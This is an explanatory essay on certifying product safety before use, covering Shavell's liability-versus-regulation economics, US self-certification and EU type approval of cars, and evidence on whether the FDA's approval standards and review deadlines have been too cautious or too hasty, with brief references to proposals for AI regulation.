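# Third-Party Auditors, Safety Cases and Regulators in Safety Certification Before Use

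## What it means to certify safety before a product is used

Ex ante safety certification is a finding that a product is safe enough, and nobody may sell or use the product without it. New medicines need this finding before doctors can prescribe them, and airliners need it before they carry passengers. Every drug has side effects and every aircraft design has some chance of failing, so the finding always includes a judgement about how much risk to accept for a particular use.

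In the strictest arrangement, a regulator makes the finding. A regulator is a public body with legal power to grant, refuse or withdraw permission. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) asks whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit the most capable AI systems. It defines "approval regulation" as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. The regulator can insist on particular tests because the firm cannot sell without them, and the firm tests more than it otherwise would because the regulator's standard for release is probably higher than its own. Carpenter and Ezell add that most of the cost comes from the tests and very little from the official decision.

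The alternative is to let the maker sell the product and to intervene once something goes wrong. Courts can order the maker to compensate victims (liability), a public authority can impose a fine, and the maker may have to call the product back for repair (a recall). Most dangerous industries are subject to both approaches. The FDA, for example, can change a drug's label or take the drug off the market years after approving it.

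### When control after the fact is enough

Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School worked out much of the economics of this choice. His *Liability for Accidents* (2008) starts from a maker who can spend an amount *x* on care. More care lowers *p(x)*, the probability of an accident that does harm *h*. Society does best when the sum *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. If the maker must pay for the harm from any accident, it faces that same sum and chooses the level of care that minimizes it, without any inspector. Under a negligence rule, the maker pays only if its care fell below the court's standard, and it will meet that standard if the court has set it at that level.

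On this account, certification seems justified only where liability fails. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is preferable: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether the injurer would face a suit, and what each system costs to run.

Makers tend to understand their own products better than officials do, which usually favours liability. But *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) covers the case where the regulator has information that firms lack. A compulsory standard can then correct for firms underestimating the danger.

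Liability deters a company less when it cannot pay in full what a court awards against it. Shavell (1986) calls such parties "judgment proof" in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A company with $50 million in assets that could do $5 billion of harm can lose only $50 million, so it takes only as much care as that loss justifies. Liability also deters less when victims don't sue, and they may not sue when an illness is hard to trace to its source or when the harm is spread thinly over many people. A court could compensate by raising damages. If only one injurer in four ever pays, awards of four times the harm restore the incentive. But larger awards are more likely to exceed what the injurer owns.

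Shavell cites estimates that running the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. But those costs arise only after harm, while a regulator generally spends money on harmless products too.

In the 1983 model, a maker that owns assets *y* and whose victims sue with probability *q* minimises *x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}*, so it takes too little care whenever *q* is below 1 or *y* is below *h*. Regulation has a different flaw, which is that the regulator has to set one standard for all firms because it cannot see how dangerous each one is.

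An invented example shows how the two flaws compare. Suppose that spending *x* million dollars on care reduces a firm's chance of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*). An accident would do $4 million of harm at half the firms in an industry and $196 million at the other half. The cost to society, which is care plus expected harm, is lowest when the low-harm firms spend $1 million on care and the high-harm firms spend $13 million. It then averages $15 million a firm. The best single standard would have every firm spend $9 million, the amount that suits the average harm of $100 million. The low-harm firms would then spend too much and the high-harm firms too little, raising the average cost to $19 million.

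| Average cost to society per firm, $ million | Liability alone | One standard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims always sue and firms can pay in full | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| Victims sue one time in four and firms can pay in full | 19 | 19 | 18.5 |
| Victims sue one time in four and firms own only $49 million | 31.25 | 19 | 19 |

In the middle row, adding liability lowers the best standard from $9 million to $1 million, because fear of a lawsuit already leads the dangerous firms to spend $6 million. Shavell proves more generally that liability alone is enough when it works fully. When it works only partly, combining it with regulation is best, usually with a lower standard than regulation alone would need. When liability hardly works at all, the best policy is to rely entirely on regulation.

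Shavell concluded in 1984 that societies had, broadly, been sensible in leaving typical torts to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment directly. Reactors and drugs fit this pattern because a reactor accident can cost more than the operator owns, and a patient who falls ill years after taking a drug may never connect the two. However, the 1983 model assumes that the regulator knows the spread of risks across the industry and that courts never blame the wrong party. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, both courts and regulators can make mistakes, and it can be efficient for regulation to replace lawsuits entirely, provided the activity is worth more to society than the harm a careless firm might do. Certification can then benefit the public and also protect the maker from unpredictable courts.

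### The five steps

Every regime for certifying safety involves the same five jobs:

1. Someone sets a standard.
2. Someone produces evidence about the product.
3. Someone assesses that evidence.
4. Someone decides whether the product may go on sale or into use.
5. Someone watches the product in use and acts if it turns out to be dangerous.

Several parties are involved in checking emergency braking in European cars. Since 7 July 2026, EU lawmakers have required all new cars and vans to have automatic brakes that detect pedestrians and cyclists (The Brussels Times, *EU imposes sweeping car safety upgrades, eyes zero road deaths by 2050*, 2026). The carmaker supplies documents and test vehicles, a laboratory does the testing, and a national authority grants or refuses approval. An inspection station checks the car again years later, and a provisional EU deal of December 2026 would add automatic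 braking to those periodic inspections (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tighter controls on odometer fraud and modern car systems inspections*).

The evidence at step two may be a set of test results or, in industries such as nuclear power, a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. At step three, third-party auditors, which are separate from both the developer and the regulator, examine the evidence and report whether the product meets a standard or a safety claim holds. They do not necessarily have the power to stop a product. A regulator may also delegate assessment tasks to another body while keeping legal responsibility for the outcome. The official who signs at step four may therefore never have seen the product, and relies on whoever did the work at steps two and three.

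### From the maker's word to the regulator's permission

Certification regimes differ mostly in who does steps three and four. With the least state involvement, the maker checks its own product and declares that it meets the standard. At the next level, the maker hires a private certifier because a buyer or an insurer wants an outside opinion, whether or not the law requires one. The state is more involved when it designates particular certifiers and makes their certificate a legal condition of sale. The EU calls these certifiers notified bodies. The state is most involved when the regulator itself makes the decision.

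*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes eight standard procedures in European product law, lettered A to H, from which lawmakers choose when they write rules for a type of product. The procedures differ in what the manufacturer does alone and in how much an outside body, or an accredited department inside the manufacturer, takes part. Lawmakers generally keep the more demanding procedures for riskier products.

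Accreditation is official confirmation that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent, which gives people who rely on it a reason to trust it. Jacobs and colleagues, who all work at Germany's accreditation body, explain that each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that assesses private certifiers and keeps monitoring them. The accreditor examines a certifier's staff, methods and independence but does not re-examine each product the certifier has assessed, so an accredited certifier can still be wrong about a particular machine. Accreditation also differs from designation, which gives a certifier a legal role under a particular law.

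How strict certification is depends on more than who certifies the product. A maker's declaration that its product meets a demanding standard, backed by heavy penalties for false declarations, may keep out more bad products than an official permit granted without close examination.

### Cars in the United States and Europe

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars, and no official approves a car at any stage. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, sets minimum standards for brakes, seat belts, crash protection and much else. *Title 49—Transportation* of the US Code requires the manufacturer to certify that each vehicle meets these standards and to fix a permanent label to it. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if reasonable care would give it reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in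 a material respect.

NHTSA checks cars after they go on sale. It buys new vehicles from dealers, so that the sample matches what customers get, and contracts independent laboratories to test them. NHTSA's *OVSC Mission* dates this programme to 1968. If a car appears to fail, the manufacturer may examine it, check the calibration of the instruments and question the laboratory staff. NHTSA engineers then decide whether the evidence justifies a full investigation, which can end in a recall. If the manufacturer refuses to recall the car, it faces a formal process that includes a public hearing, after which the head of the agency makes a final decision.

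NHTSA publishes its laboratory test procedures, but passing those tests doesn't guarantee that a car complies, because they may be milder than the standard itself. NHTSA (2020) confirmed that the procedures govern the agency's own testing, and that manufacturers need not design a vehicle to fit them before certifying it. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for knowing that its car complies, using whatever evidence it can find. The American Automotive Policy Council, a lobby for US carmakers, calls the system's usual name, "self-certification", misleading, because the government writes the standards, tests cars on sale and requires manufacturers to report problems. That objection is fair for steps one and five, but the manufacturer still decides whether to sell the car.

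Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018), a public authority must approve a *type* of vehicle, meaning a design, before it can be sold. The manufacturer applies to one approval authority in one member state. The authority designates laboratories, which test representative vehicles and may demand access to their software. It must refuse a design that fails the requirements, or one that meets them all but still presents a serious risk to safety. Approval allows the manufacturer to sell the design throughout the Union, and after a refusal it cannot submit the same design in another member state.

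Even so, the system relies heavily on the manufacturer's word. The authority approves the design, and the manufacturer then issues a certificate for each car declaring that it matches. To check those declarations, the authority samples cars at the factory at least once every three years, unless another rule sets the frequency. A separate market surveillance authority, which must operate independently of the approval authority, tests vehicles already on the market. It must run at least one test for every 40,000 new registrations in the previous year, and never fewer than five, so a country that registered two million vehicles must run at least 50. The European Commission also runs its own tests and may hire a laboratory for them, but not the one that did the original approval test. If a car does not comply, the manufacturer must fix it, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

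An American buyer may drive a non-compliant car before anyone outside the manufacturer has tested it, while a European buyer may have to wait for the authority to finish its work even if nothing is wrong with the car.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful refusal

Those are the two errors possible at step four. Wrongful approval means letting through a product that the decision-maker should have stopped, and wrongful refusal means stopping or delaying one that they should have let through. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors, but which is which depends on the starting assumption. If a product counts as unsafe until the evidence shows otherwise, wrongful approval is the Type I error and wrongful refusal is the Type II error. Some authors start by assuming the product is safe, which reverses the labels.

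With a fixed body of evidence, a regulator can approve fewer unsafe products only by rejecting more safe ones, and vice versa. For example, safe products might score 60 on average on a test and unsafe ones 40, with the scores in each group normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. A regulator who approves everything above 50 would approve about 16 per cent of the unsafe products and reject about 16 per cent of the safe ones. Raising the pass mark to 60 would reduce approvals of unsafe products to about 2 per cent, but half of the safe products would fail.

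Better evidence can reduce both errors. If the regulator averages four independent runs of the same test, the scatter halves, and a pass mark of 50 then wrongly admits about 2 per cent of unsafe products and wrongly rejects about 2 per cent of safe ones. The improvement depends on the runs being independent, since averaging would not remove a fault that all four share. The extra testing also takes time and money, and it delays safe products as well as unsafe ones.

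## How a regulator decides how much proof to demand

The right pass mark depends on how much each of the two errors costs. Suppose that approving a safe product brings a benefit *B*, approving an unsafe one does harm *H*, and refusing a product does neither. If the regulator puts the probability that the product is safe at *p*, approval brings an expected benefit of *pB* and an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*H*. The benefit is the larger of the two when

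*p > H/(H + B)*

If *B* is 1 and *H* is 4, the bar is 4/5, or 0.80. Among 100 products that just reach it, the 80 safe ones would bring 80 units of benefit and the 20 unsafe ones would do 80 units of harm, so the two would cancel out. The bar depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit. When the two are equal, a product needs only to be more likely safe than not. The regulator should require 99 per cent confidence that a product is safe when the harm is 99 times the benefit.

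New evidence changes *p* but not the threshold. If a product falls short, the regulator can ask for another test. This is worthwhile if the result might change the decision and the delay does less harm than the mistakes the test prevents.

### Visible and invisible victims

Officials may weigh the two errors differently from the public. Suppose they give harm five times as much weight as the public does, because they expect to be blamed for it. They will act as if *H* were 20, and the bar rises to 20/21, or about 0.95. They then refuse every product whose probability of being safe is between 0.80 and 0.95, although approving it would benefit the public on average. For example, approving 100 products that each have a 0.90 probability of being safe would bring, on average, 90 units of benefit and 40 units of harm, so refusing them all deprives the public of a net 50 units.

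Milton Friedman argued, in remarks that Econlib reproduces, that an FDA employee who rejects a drug that might have saved millions of lives suffers no consequences, because nobody will ever know about those lives. An employee who approves a drug like thalidomide, the sedative that caused birth defects, is blamed and may lose the job. In FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), the economist Alex Tabarrok wrote that the people who die waiting for a good drug lie in "an invisible graveyard".

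An essay on the website FDAReview, *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction of New Drugs*, adds that wrongful approvals tend to correct themselves. Patients fall ill, doctors complain, lawyers sue and the authorities review the drug again. A wrongful refusal prompts no such response, so the essay recommends special vigilance against it. A harmful drug does less harm if it is withdrawn quickly, which lowers *H* in the formula and therefore the bar. If withdrawal prevented half the harm in the example above, the bar would fall from 0.80 to 0.67. But quick withdrawal depends on someone noticing the harm and connecting it with the drug. Refusals are not always final either, since a company that believes in its drug has good reason to run another trial.

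The essay also quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, arguing that a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is one anecdote from someone who became a prominent critic of the agency. It is good evidence that fear of blame affected some decisions, but it can't show how much that fear raised the standard of proof in general.

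### Pressure to approve

The argument from lopsided blame depends on the victims of delay staying invisible. People with AIDS became very visible in the 1980s and 1990s by campaigning for faster access to experimental drugs. *Unhealthy Pharmaceutical Regulation* quotes one recollection that FDA staff "didn't realize they were protecting people to death" until these patients alerted them. The FDAReview essay treats AIDS as a rare exception, but other patients have since organized in the same way.

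In 2016 the FDA approved eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease that mostly affects boys. An advisory panel had voted against the drug after hearing from patients and their families. Debra Miller, who founded CureDuchenne, said the worst outcome would be to deny access and learn that the drug worked "after we've lost a generation of boys", as MedShadow's *Patient Advocacy Groups* reports. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) mentions this controversy alongside the 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug that patient groups had also supported despite disputes about whether it worked.

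Companies also press for approval, sometimes through patients. According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Drug Money*, federal law required the FDA to negotiate its plan for reviewing drugs with the industry, but only to consult patients and consumers. Many of the patient and consumer groups the FDA consulted had ties to drug companies. People harmed by delays in approval are therefore most likely to be heard when a company has a product to sell them.

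Legislators have pushed regulators toward both more caution and faster reviews. At a congressional hearing in 1974, several FDA reviewers complained of pressure to approve drugs they thought ineffective or even unsafe, as a former official recalls in an FDA oral history. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies for reviewing their applications. In return, the FDA agreed that by 1997 it would review 90 per cent of standard new drugs within 12 months and 90 per cent of priority drugs within six.

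Missing such a deadline is embarrassing. Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, told *Harvard Magazine* (*Prescription for Error?*, 2008) that reputation is "a very big incentive for agencies". With Justin Grimmer, he built a model in which doubling the penalty for lateness more than doubles the chance of a mistaken decision. Pressure for speed has continued. In 2026, PharmaVoice reported concerns about who was making decisions under a new priority voucher scheme and what criteria they were using. The FDA had delayed two reviews in the scheme because of doubts about safety and efficacy.

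### Reputation with several audiences

Carpenter argues more broadly that agencies act to protect their reputations. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he describes the FDA's reputation for competence and vigilance as both the main source of its power and a limit on it. An agency with a good reputation can more easily recruit staff, resist budget cuts and win support for its programmes. But it has several audiences, including doctors, companies, patients and Congress, and a decision that impresses one may anger another.

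*Drug Kingpin*, a critical review of Carpenter's book in Issues in Science and Technology, takes his theory to mean that regulators win their colleagues' esteem by refusing products that might do harm. That reading would support Friedman. But Carpenter argued in 2004 that patient advocates had made wrongful refusals more visible, which brings the blame for them closer to the blame for wrongful approvals.

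Suppose again that officials feel harm five times as strongly as the public. If they also feel the loss from a wrongful refusal five times as strongly, the bar returns to 0.80. If they feel that loss only three times as strongly, the bar is 20/23, or about 0.87. The bar would then vary between diseases depending on how well patients had organized, even where the drugs had the same benefits and risks. But reputation theory predicts very little unless we can say in advance which audience an agency will listen to.

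Concern for reputation may also explain why regulators approve products slowly or only in part. *Judged in Hindsight* (Malladi, 2020) models a regulator who doesn't know how likely a product is to be good and expects critics to judge the decision once the product's quality is known. The regulator may open only a share *y* of the market. If the worst possible harm is 4 and the largest possible lost benefit is 1, the regulator risks criticism of 4*y* for a bad product and 1 − *y* for a good one. To make the larger of these as small as possible, the regulator sets *y* at one fifth and keeps the rest of the market closed, even if waiting will bring no new information. Under the simple rule at the start of this section, partial approval would make no sense, because a product worth approving at all is worth approving for everyone.

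### Thresholds for deadly and milder diseases

A clinical trial compares patients who receive a new drug with patients who receive a placebo or an existing treatment. By custom, the difference between the groups counts as convincing if a drug with no effect would have at most a 2.5 per cent chance of producing one that large. This 2.5 per cent limit is the false-positive threshold, and it is usually the same however serious the disease is.

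Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do patients the least harm. Their method is Bayesian because they assign a probability that the drug works before the trial begins. They then find the trial size and threshold with the lowest expected harm to patients. They assume that a drug either has one particular beneficial effect or has no benefit and harmful side effects, with a 50 per cent chance of each. Approving a useless drug harms each patient by *c*₁, the harm from side effects. Refusing a useful one harms each patient by *c*₂, the severity of the disease under existing treatment. Both harms are multiplied by the number of patients.

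The trial itself harms patients. If the drug is useless, everyone who receives it in the trial suffers the side effects. If it works, each additional participant delays it for all the other patients, and Montazerhodjat and Lo set the harm from that delay at 0.004 per cent of the total harm from refusing the drug. The delay from a trial with 1,000 people in each group therefore does 4 per cent as much harm as never approving the drug.

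The severity estimates use 2010 US figures for deaths, years lived with disability and the number of people with each disease. Severity is the sum of deaths and years lived with disability, divided by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, which is used as *c*₁ for every drug.

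The best cut-off for a trial's test score is *d*/2 − ln(*k*)/*d*. Here *d* is the average score of a drug that works, which rises with the size of the trial, and *k* is *c*₂/*c*₁ when the starting probability is 50 per cent. If the two errors are equally harmful at that probability, the best cut-off is halfway between the average scores of useless and useful drugs. For pancreatic cancer, *d* is 2.83, which puts the halfway point at 1.42, but *k* is about 10, which lowers the best cut-off to about 0.6, compared with the customary 1.96.

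This is the approval rule in another form, with *c*₁ as the harm and *c*₂ as the benefit. The last column of the table applies *H/(H + B)* to the severity scores.

| Disease | Severity | Patients in each group | Best false-positive threshold | Lowest acceptable probability that the drug works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 13% |
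| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 1,845 | 5.1% | 28% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% | 37% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 58% |

Montazerhodjat and Lo covered 25 leading causes of death. The best threshold was above 2.5 per cent for 20 of them and below it for five, including diabetes and breast cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gave best thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

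With a threshold of 27.9 per cent, more than a quarter of useless drugs would pass. If half the drugs tested work, about 22 per cent of those approved for pancreatic cancer would be useless. Keeping the customary threshold in the same trial would reduce that to 3 per cent, but the regulator would then refuse about 19 per cent of the drugs that work, rather than about 1 per cent.

The exact thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a drug has a 50 per cent chance of working. Montazerhodjat and Lo report that raising this to 60 per cent would raise the threshold for pancreatic cancer to 51.2 per cent, so just over half of useless drugs would pass. If only one drug in five worked, their formula would give about 14 per cent for a trial of the same size. That is still far above 2.5 per cent, so the case for leniency with pancreatic cancer holds even under a much more pessimistic assumption.

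### What the calculation leaves out

The model treats the supply of drugs as fixed. Tabarrok objected that expensive trials discourage companies from developing drugs, so the analysis understates the harm caution does. The objection is fair, but it also counts against the model's recommendation of larger trials. A conventional trial needs 1,345 patients in each group to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting the assumed effect, and the model recommends a larger trial than that for 22 of the 25 diseases. This is partly because it counts only damage to health, not the financial cost of trials. A lenient threshold might also encourage companies to submit weaker drugs, which would lower the starting probability.

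The model also doesn't allow anyone to correct a decision later. It assumes that a bad drug, once approved, harms the whole group of patients, and that a good drug that fails its trial is lost to them. In practice, regulators can withdraw a bad drug and companies can test a good one again. Another weakness is that the model uses one figure for side effects, even though a harsh cancer drug and a mild blood-pressure pill carry different risks.

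The comparison with 2.5 per cent may also make the FDA look more rigid than it is. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the agency already adjusts the risk it will accept to patients' needs, but as a result its rules seem to differ from case to case. The calculation might be more useful for making those adjustments consistent than for proving that the FDA is too strict.

Chaudhuri and colleagues replaced the disease statistics with patients' preferences. They used a survey in which people with heart failure chose between hypothetical devices with different risks and benefits. If the device in their main example worked, it would give patients an extra year of life with marked limits on physical activity. It would raise the risk of death within 30 days by 0.5 percentage points and the risk of complications by 10 points.

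By those preferences, a wrongful approval was 3.52 times as bad for patients as a wrongful refusal, which puts the bar for approval at 0.78. In a trial with 600 people in each group, the best false-positive threshold was 3.2 per cent, close to the customary figure. It rose to 7.7 per cent if the added risk of complications was 5 percentage points and fell to 1.3 per cent if the added risk was 12.5 points.

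The patients disagreed widely. The best threshold for the more risk-tolerant group was 9.4 per cent, while the risk-averse group would not have wanted the device even if it worked. A regulator that sets a single threshold has to go against one group's preferences, unless it approves the device and leaves the choice to patients and their doctors. Device makers and the FDA paid for the study and employed many of its authors. The makers had an interest in a lenient answer, although the main result was modest and helps them little.

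### How companies choose what to submit

Regulators review only the products that companies choose to submit. Carpenter and Ting, in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (2007), had data on 16,723 drugs that had reached human testing in the United States. Companies had submitted 2,789 of them to the FDA, or about one in six, and had abandoned the rest or left their status unresolved. Companies consider what the regulator will do when they make that choice, so the regulator's standard affects which products are submitted as well as which are approved.

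In Carpenter and Ting's model, a company knows more than the regulator about how good its product is. The company can submit the product, pay for a test whose result everyone sees, or give up. It can test at most twice. The regulator wants a higher standard of quality than the company does.

Suppose a regulator requires an expected quality of at least 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. A strong product starts with an expected quality of 0.40 and a weak one with 0.30. One successful test raises the strong product to 0.45 but the weak one only to 0.36, and a second success would raise the weak one to 0.42. When a company applies after one success, the regulator cannot tell whether its product is strong or weak. If 40 per cent of products are strong and every company with one success applies, the average quality is just under 0.41 and the regulator should refuse them all. If only companies with strong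 products apply, the regulator should approve them all, but then companies with weak products would apply too. As a result, some companies with weak products apply, and the regulator refuses a share of all applications. Even when it decides as sensibly as it can, it approves some weak products and refuses some strong ones.

The cost of testing determines how many applications the regulator has to refuse. After one success, a company with a weak product can apply at once or test again. Expensive tests make applying at once more tempting, so the regulator must refuse more early applications to discourage it. Large, experienced companies can test more cheaply, so the regulator can be more lenient with their early applications, and it approves more bad products from them as a result. With late applications, the regulator is more lenient towards small companies, because a small company that has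 kept paying for tests after a failure shows confidence in its product. It therefore wrongly approves more late applications from small companies. Wrongful refusals are less common for large companies that apply early and small companies that apply late.

Carpenter and Ting looked for these patterns in FDA decisions. They used indirect measures of wrongful approvals, which can't be observed directly. For 196 drugs approved between 1976 and 1985, they counted the lines of serious label changes that congressional auditors had recorded. For 1,071 later drugs, they checked whether the drug had left the market in at least one other highly developed country (6.1 per cent had) or had failed to enter at least five such markets. They measured a company's size by how many experimental drugs it had developed before.

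Among larger companies whose drugs had gone through long development, more experience was associated with fewer apparent errors, as the model predicts. In the later data, a typical increase in experience was associated with a drop of 9 percentage points in foreign withdrawals. The evidence on drugs with short development is much weaker. More experience was clearly associated with more errors in only one group of 18 drugs, and the association disappeared when Carpenter and Ting expanded the group to 34.

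Carpenter and Ting also found some evidence that shorter approval times went with fewer wrongful approvals. In their model, when applying is burdensome, companies apply only if they are confident, so the regulator trusts them more and makes more wrongful approvals. Making applications less burdensome reverses this. The result is compatible with Carpenter's warning about deadlines, which concerns a rush in the last weeks before a deadline rather than a generally faster process. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that better methods of spotting dangerous drugs might explain the improvement. Their statistical tests cover only drugs that the FDA approved, so they provide no evidence on which companies suffer most from wrongful refusals.

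## Whether safety regulators have been too cautious in practice

Most of the evidence on this question comes from American medicine, because in 1962 Congress made drug approval much harder and economists could compare the years before and after. Until then, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and the FDA had at most 180 days to block it. The 1962 amendments also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over how companies ran their clinical trials.

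### New drugs after 1962

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, studied how the 1962 amendments to US drug law affected the introduction of new chemical entities, which are drugs based on a single chemical formula not sold before. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate what would have happened without the amendments, Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted new drugs from prescription sales, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, 25 more than the actual average. He attributed the whole difference to the amendments.

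Patients might still have gained from the 1962 amendments if the drugs kept off the market were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if companies had been fooling doctors before 1962, sales of their drugs should have fallen once doctors had used them, and on the whole they didn't. He also looked at hospitals, where expert committees often chose which drugs to stock. A year after launch, drugs introduced just before the amendments had 5.6 per cent of sales in their categories in hospitals and 14.0 per cent elsewhere. Four years after launch, the shares were 11.8 and 13.6 per cent. The early gap looks like experts avoiding bad drugs, but it had nearly closed by the fourth year.

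The best evidence for the amendments came from the American Medical Association's reviews of individual drugs. Reading these as harshly as he could, Peltzman classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 (20 per cent) as ineffective or no better than something cheaper, compared with 9 of 94 (just under 10 per cent) from 1964–70. He did not accept this as proof of an improvement, since a difference that large would arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

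Sam Peltzman estimated that the 1962 US drug amendments cost consumers $300 million to $400 million a year in drugs that never reached the market, and another $50 million through weaker price competition. The amendments saved them $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs if doctors didn't learn from experience, and less than half that if they did. By his estimate, the net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 per cent tax on Americans' drug spending.

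The projection is based on only 15 annual observations. The number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments. The equation accounts for that fall, but the result depends on its prediction that numbers would have recovered. Peltzman also valued drugs by what people paid for them, which works only if doctors can tell whether a drug helps. A doctor whose patients recover after taking a useless pill may keep prescribing it. There was some learning, since the market share of the 16 doubtful drugs fell by about 13 per cent a year, but no single doctor sees enough patients to judge whether a drug prevents heart attacks, for example.

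Peltzman left drug safety to a longer companion study, so the article provides much weaker evidence about the cost of requiring proof that drugs are safe than about the cost of requiring proof that they work.

### Counting deaths from delay

A comparison with Britain supports part of Peltzman's result. He cites figures from William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, who found that the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. A worldwide shortage of ideas for new drugs should have affected both countries. The fall relative to Britain is 54 per cent, somewhat less than the 66 per cent that Peltzman's equation gives for the same years. Peltzman argues that the comparison understates the effect, because British firms also sold to Americans and would have dropped some drugs because of the American law.

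Wardell called the delay between a drug's arrival abroad and its arrival in the United States the "drug lag", and he tried to count the deaths it caused. In his best-known estimate, he calculated that the late introduction of alprenolol, a beta-blocker that reduces the heart's workload, caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting consider the claim plausible but warn that Wardell used no rigorous statistical method, and they knew of no attempt to replicate his estimate. The journalist Philip Hilts later gave a lower number of deaths and blamed the FDA less, but they found that his account also lacked detail.

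An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attributes 8,000 to 15,000 deaths a year to a delay of more than three years in approving misoprostol, a drug for gastric bleeding. It attributes more than 10,000 a year to the delay in approving streptokinase, which dissolves clots in the arteries of the heart. The article does not explain how these figures were calculated. Such an estimate requires the number of patients who would have taken the drug, the share of them it would have saved, the length of the delay and how much of the delay the regulator caused. The last is the hardest to determine, since a company may apply late in one country for its own reasons.

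Estimates of the harm from wrongful approvals can be equally alarming. Carpenter and Ting's example is Vioxx, an arthritis drug that Merck withdrew in 2004 after a trial showed that it doubled the rate of heart attacks and strokes. An FDA epidemiologist suggested in a controversial memorandum that it had caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003, or roughly 5,000 to 11,000 a year, which is about the same as Wardell's figure for beta-blockers. Comparing the worst case on each side doesn't show which error is more common.

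### Paying for faster review

The user fees that Congress introduced in 1992 are a cleaner test because they paid for faster reviews without changing the legal standard for approval. Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues found in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that approval times fell from 24.2 months to 14.2 between 1991 and 2002. They attribute about two thirds of the fall to the fees, which had most of their effect in the first five years.

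In *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, Philipson and Sun estimate the benefit of faster FDA reviews at $18 billion to $31 billion, and the cost of reduced safety at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even with the smallest benefit and the largest cost, the public gains $1.4 billion. This is the most persuasive evidence that the FDA had been too slow. It doesn't show that the FDA had been asking for too much proof, because companies still had to meet the same standard.

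### Approvals just before the deadline

The deadlines may themselves have done some harm. In 2008 Carpenter and two medical researchers, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported that the FDA approved many drugs just before the deadline and that these drugs later had more safety problems. The FDA could not reproduce the researchers' numbers. FDA official Douglas Throckmorton said that the agency approved the vast majority of drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*.

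Carpenter admitted missing four or five severe warnings and published corrected figures, which KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports alongside the originals. Of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later received the FDA's most serious warning or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 other drugs. The original figures were 14 and 3 per cent. The corrected percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so a few classification errors can change the result substantially. The near-deadline group made up only 28 per cent of the total, which is hard to reconcile with Throckmorton's "vast majority" unless the two sides defined "just before" differently.

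In a later and longer study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011), Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues again found that decisions piled up before deadlines and that the drugs concerned had more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They suspected that deadlines harm the final stage of review, when officials settle the label's wording and plan how to manage known risks. But Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reported that the relationship between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant once they had cleaned the data and controlled for other plausible causes. Clark Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had disputed the 2008 study, so the agency was to some extent defending its own record.

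In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing and colleagues (2017) followed the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. Later safety events were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near the FDA's review deadline as among other products (95 per cent confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the others.

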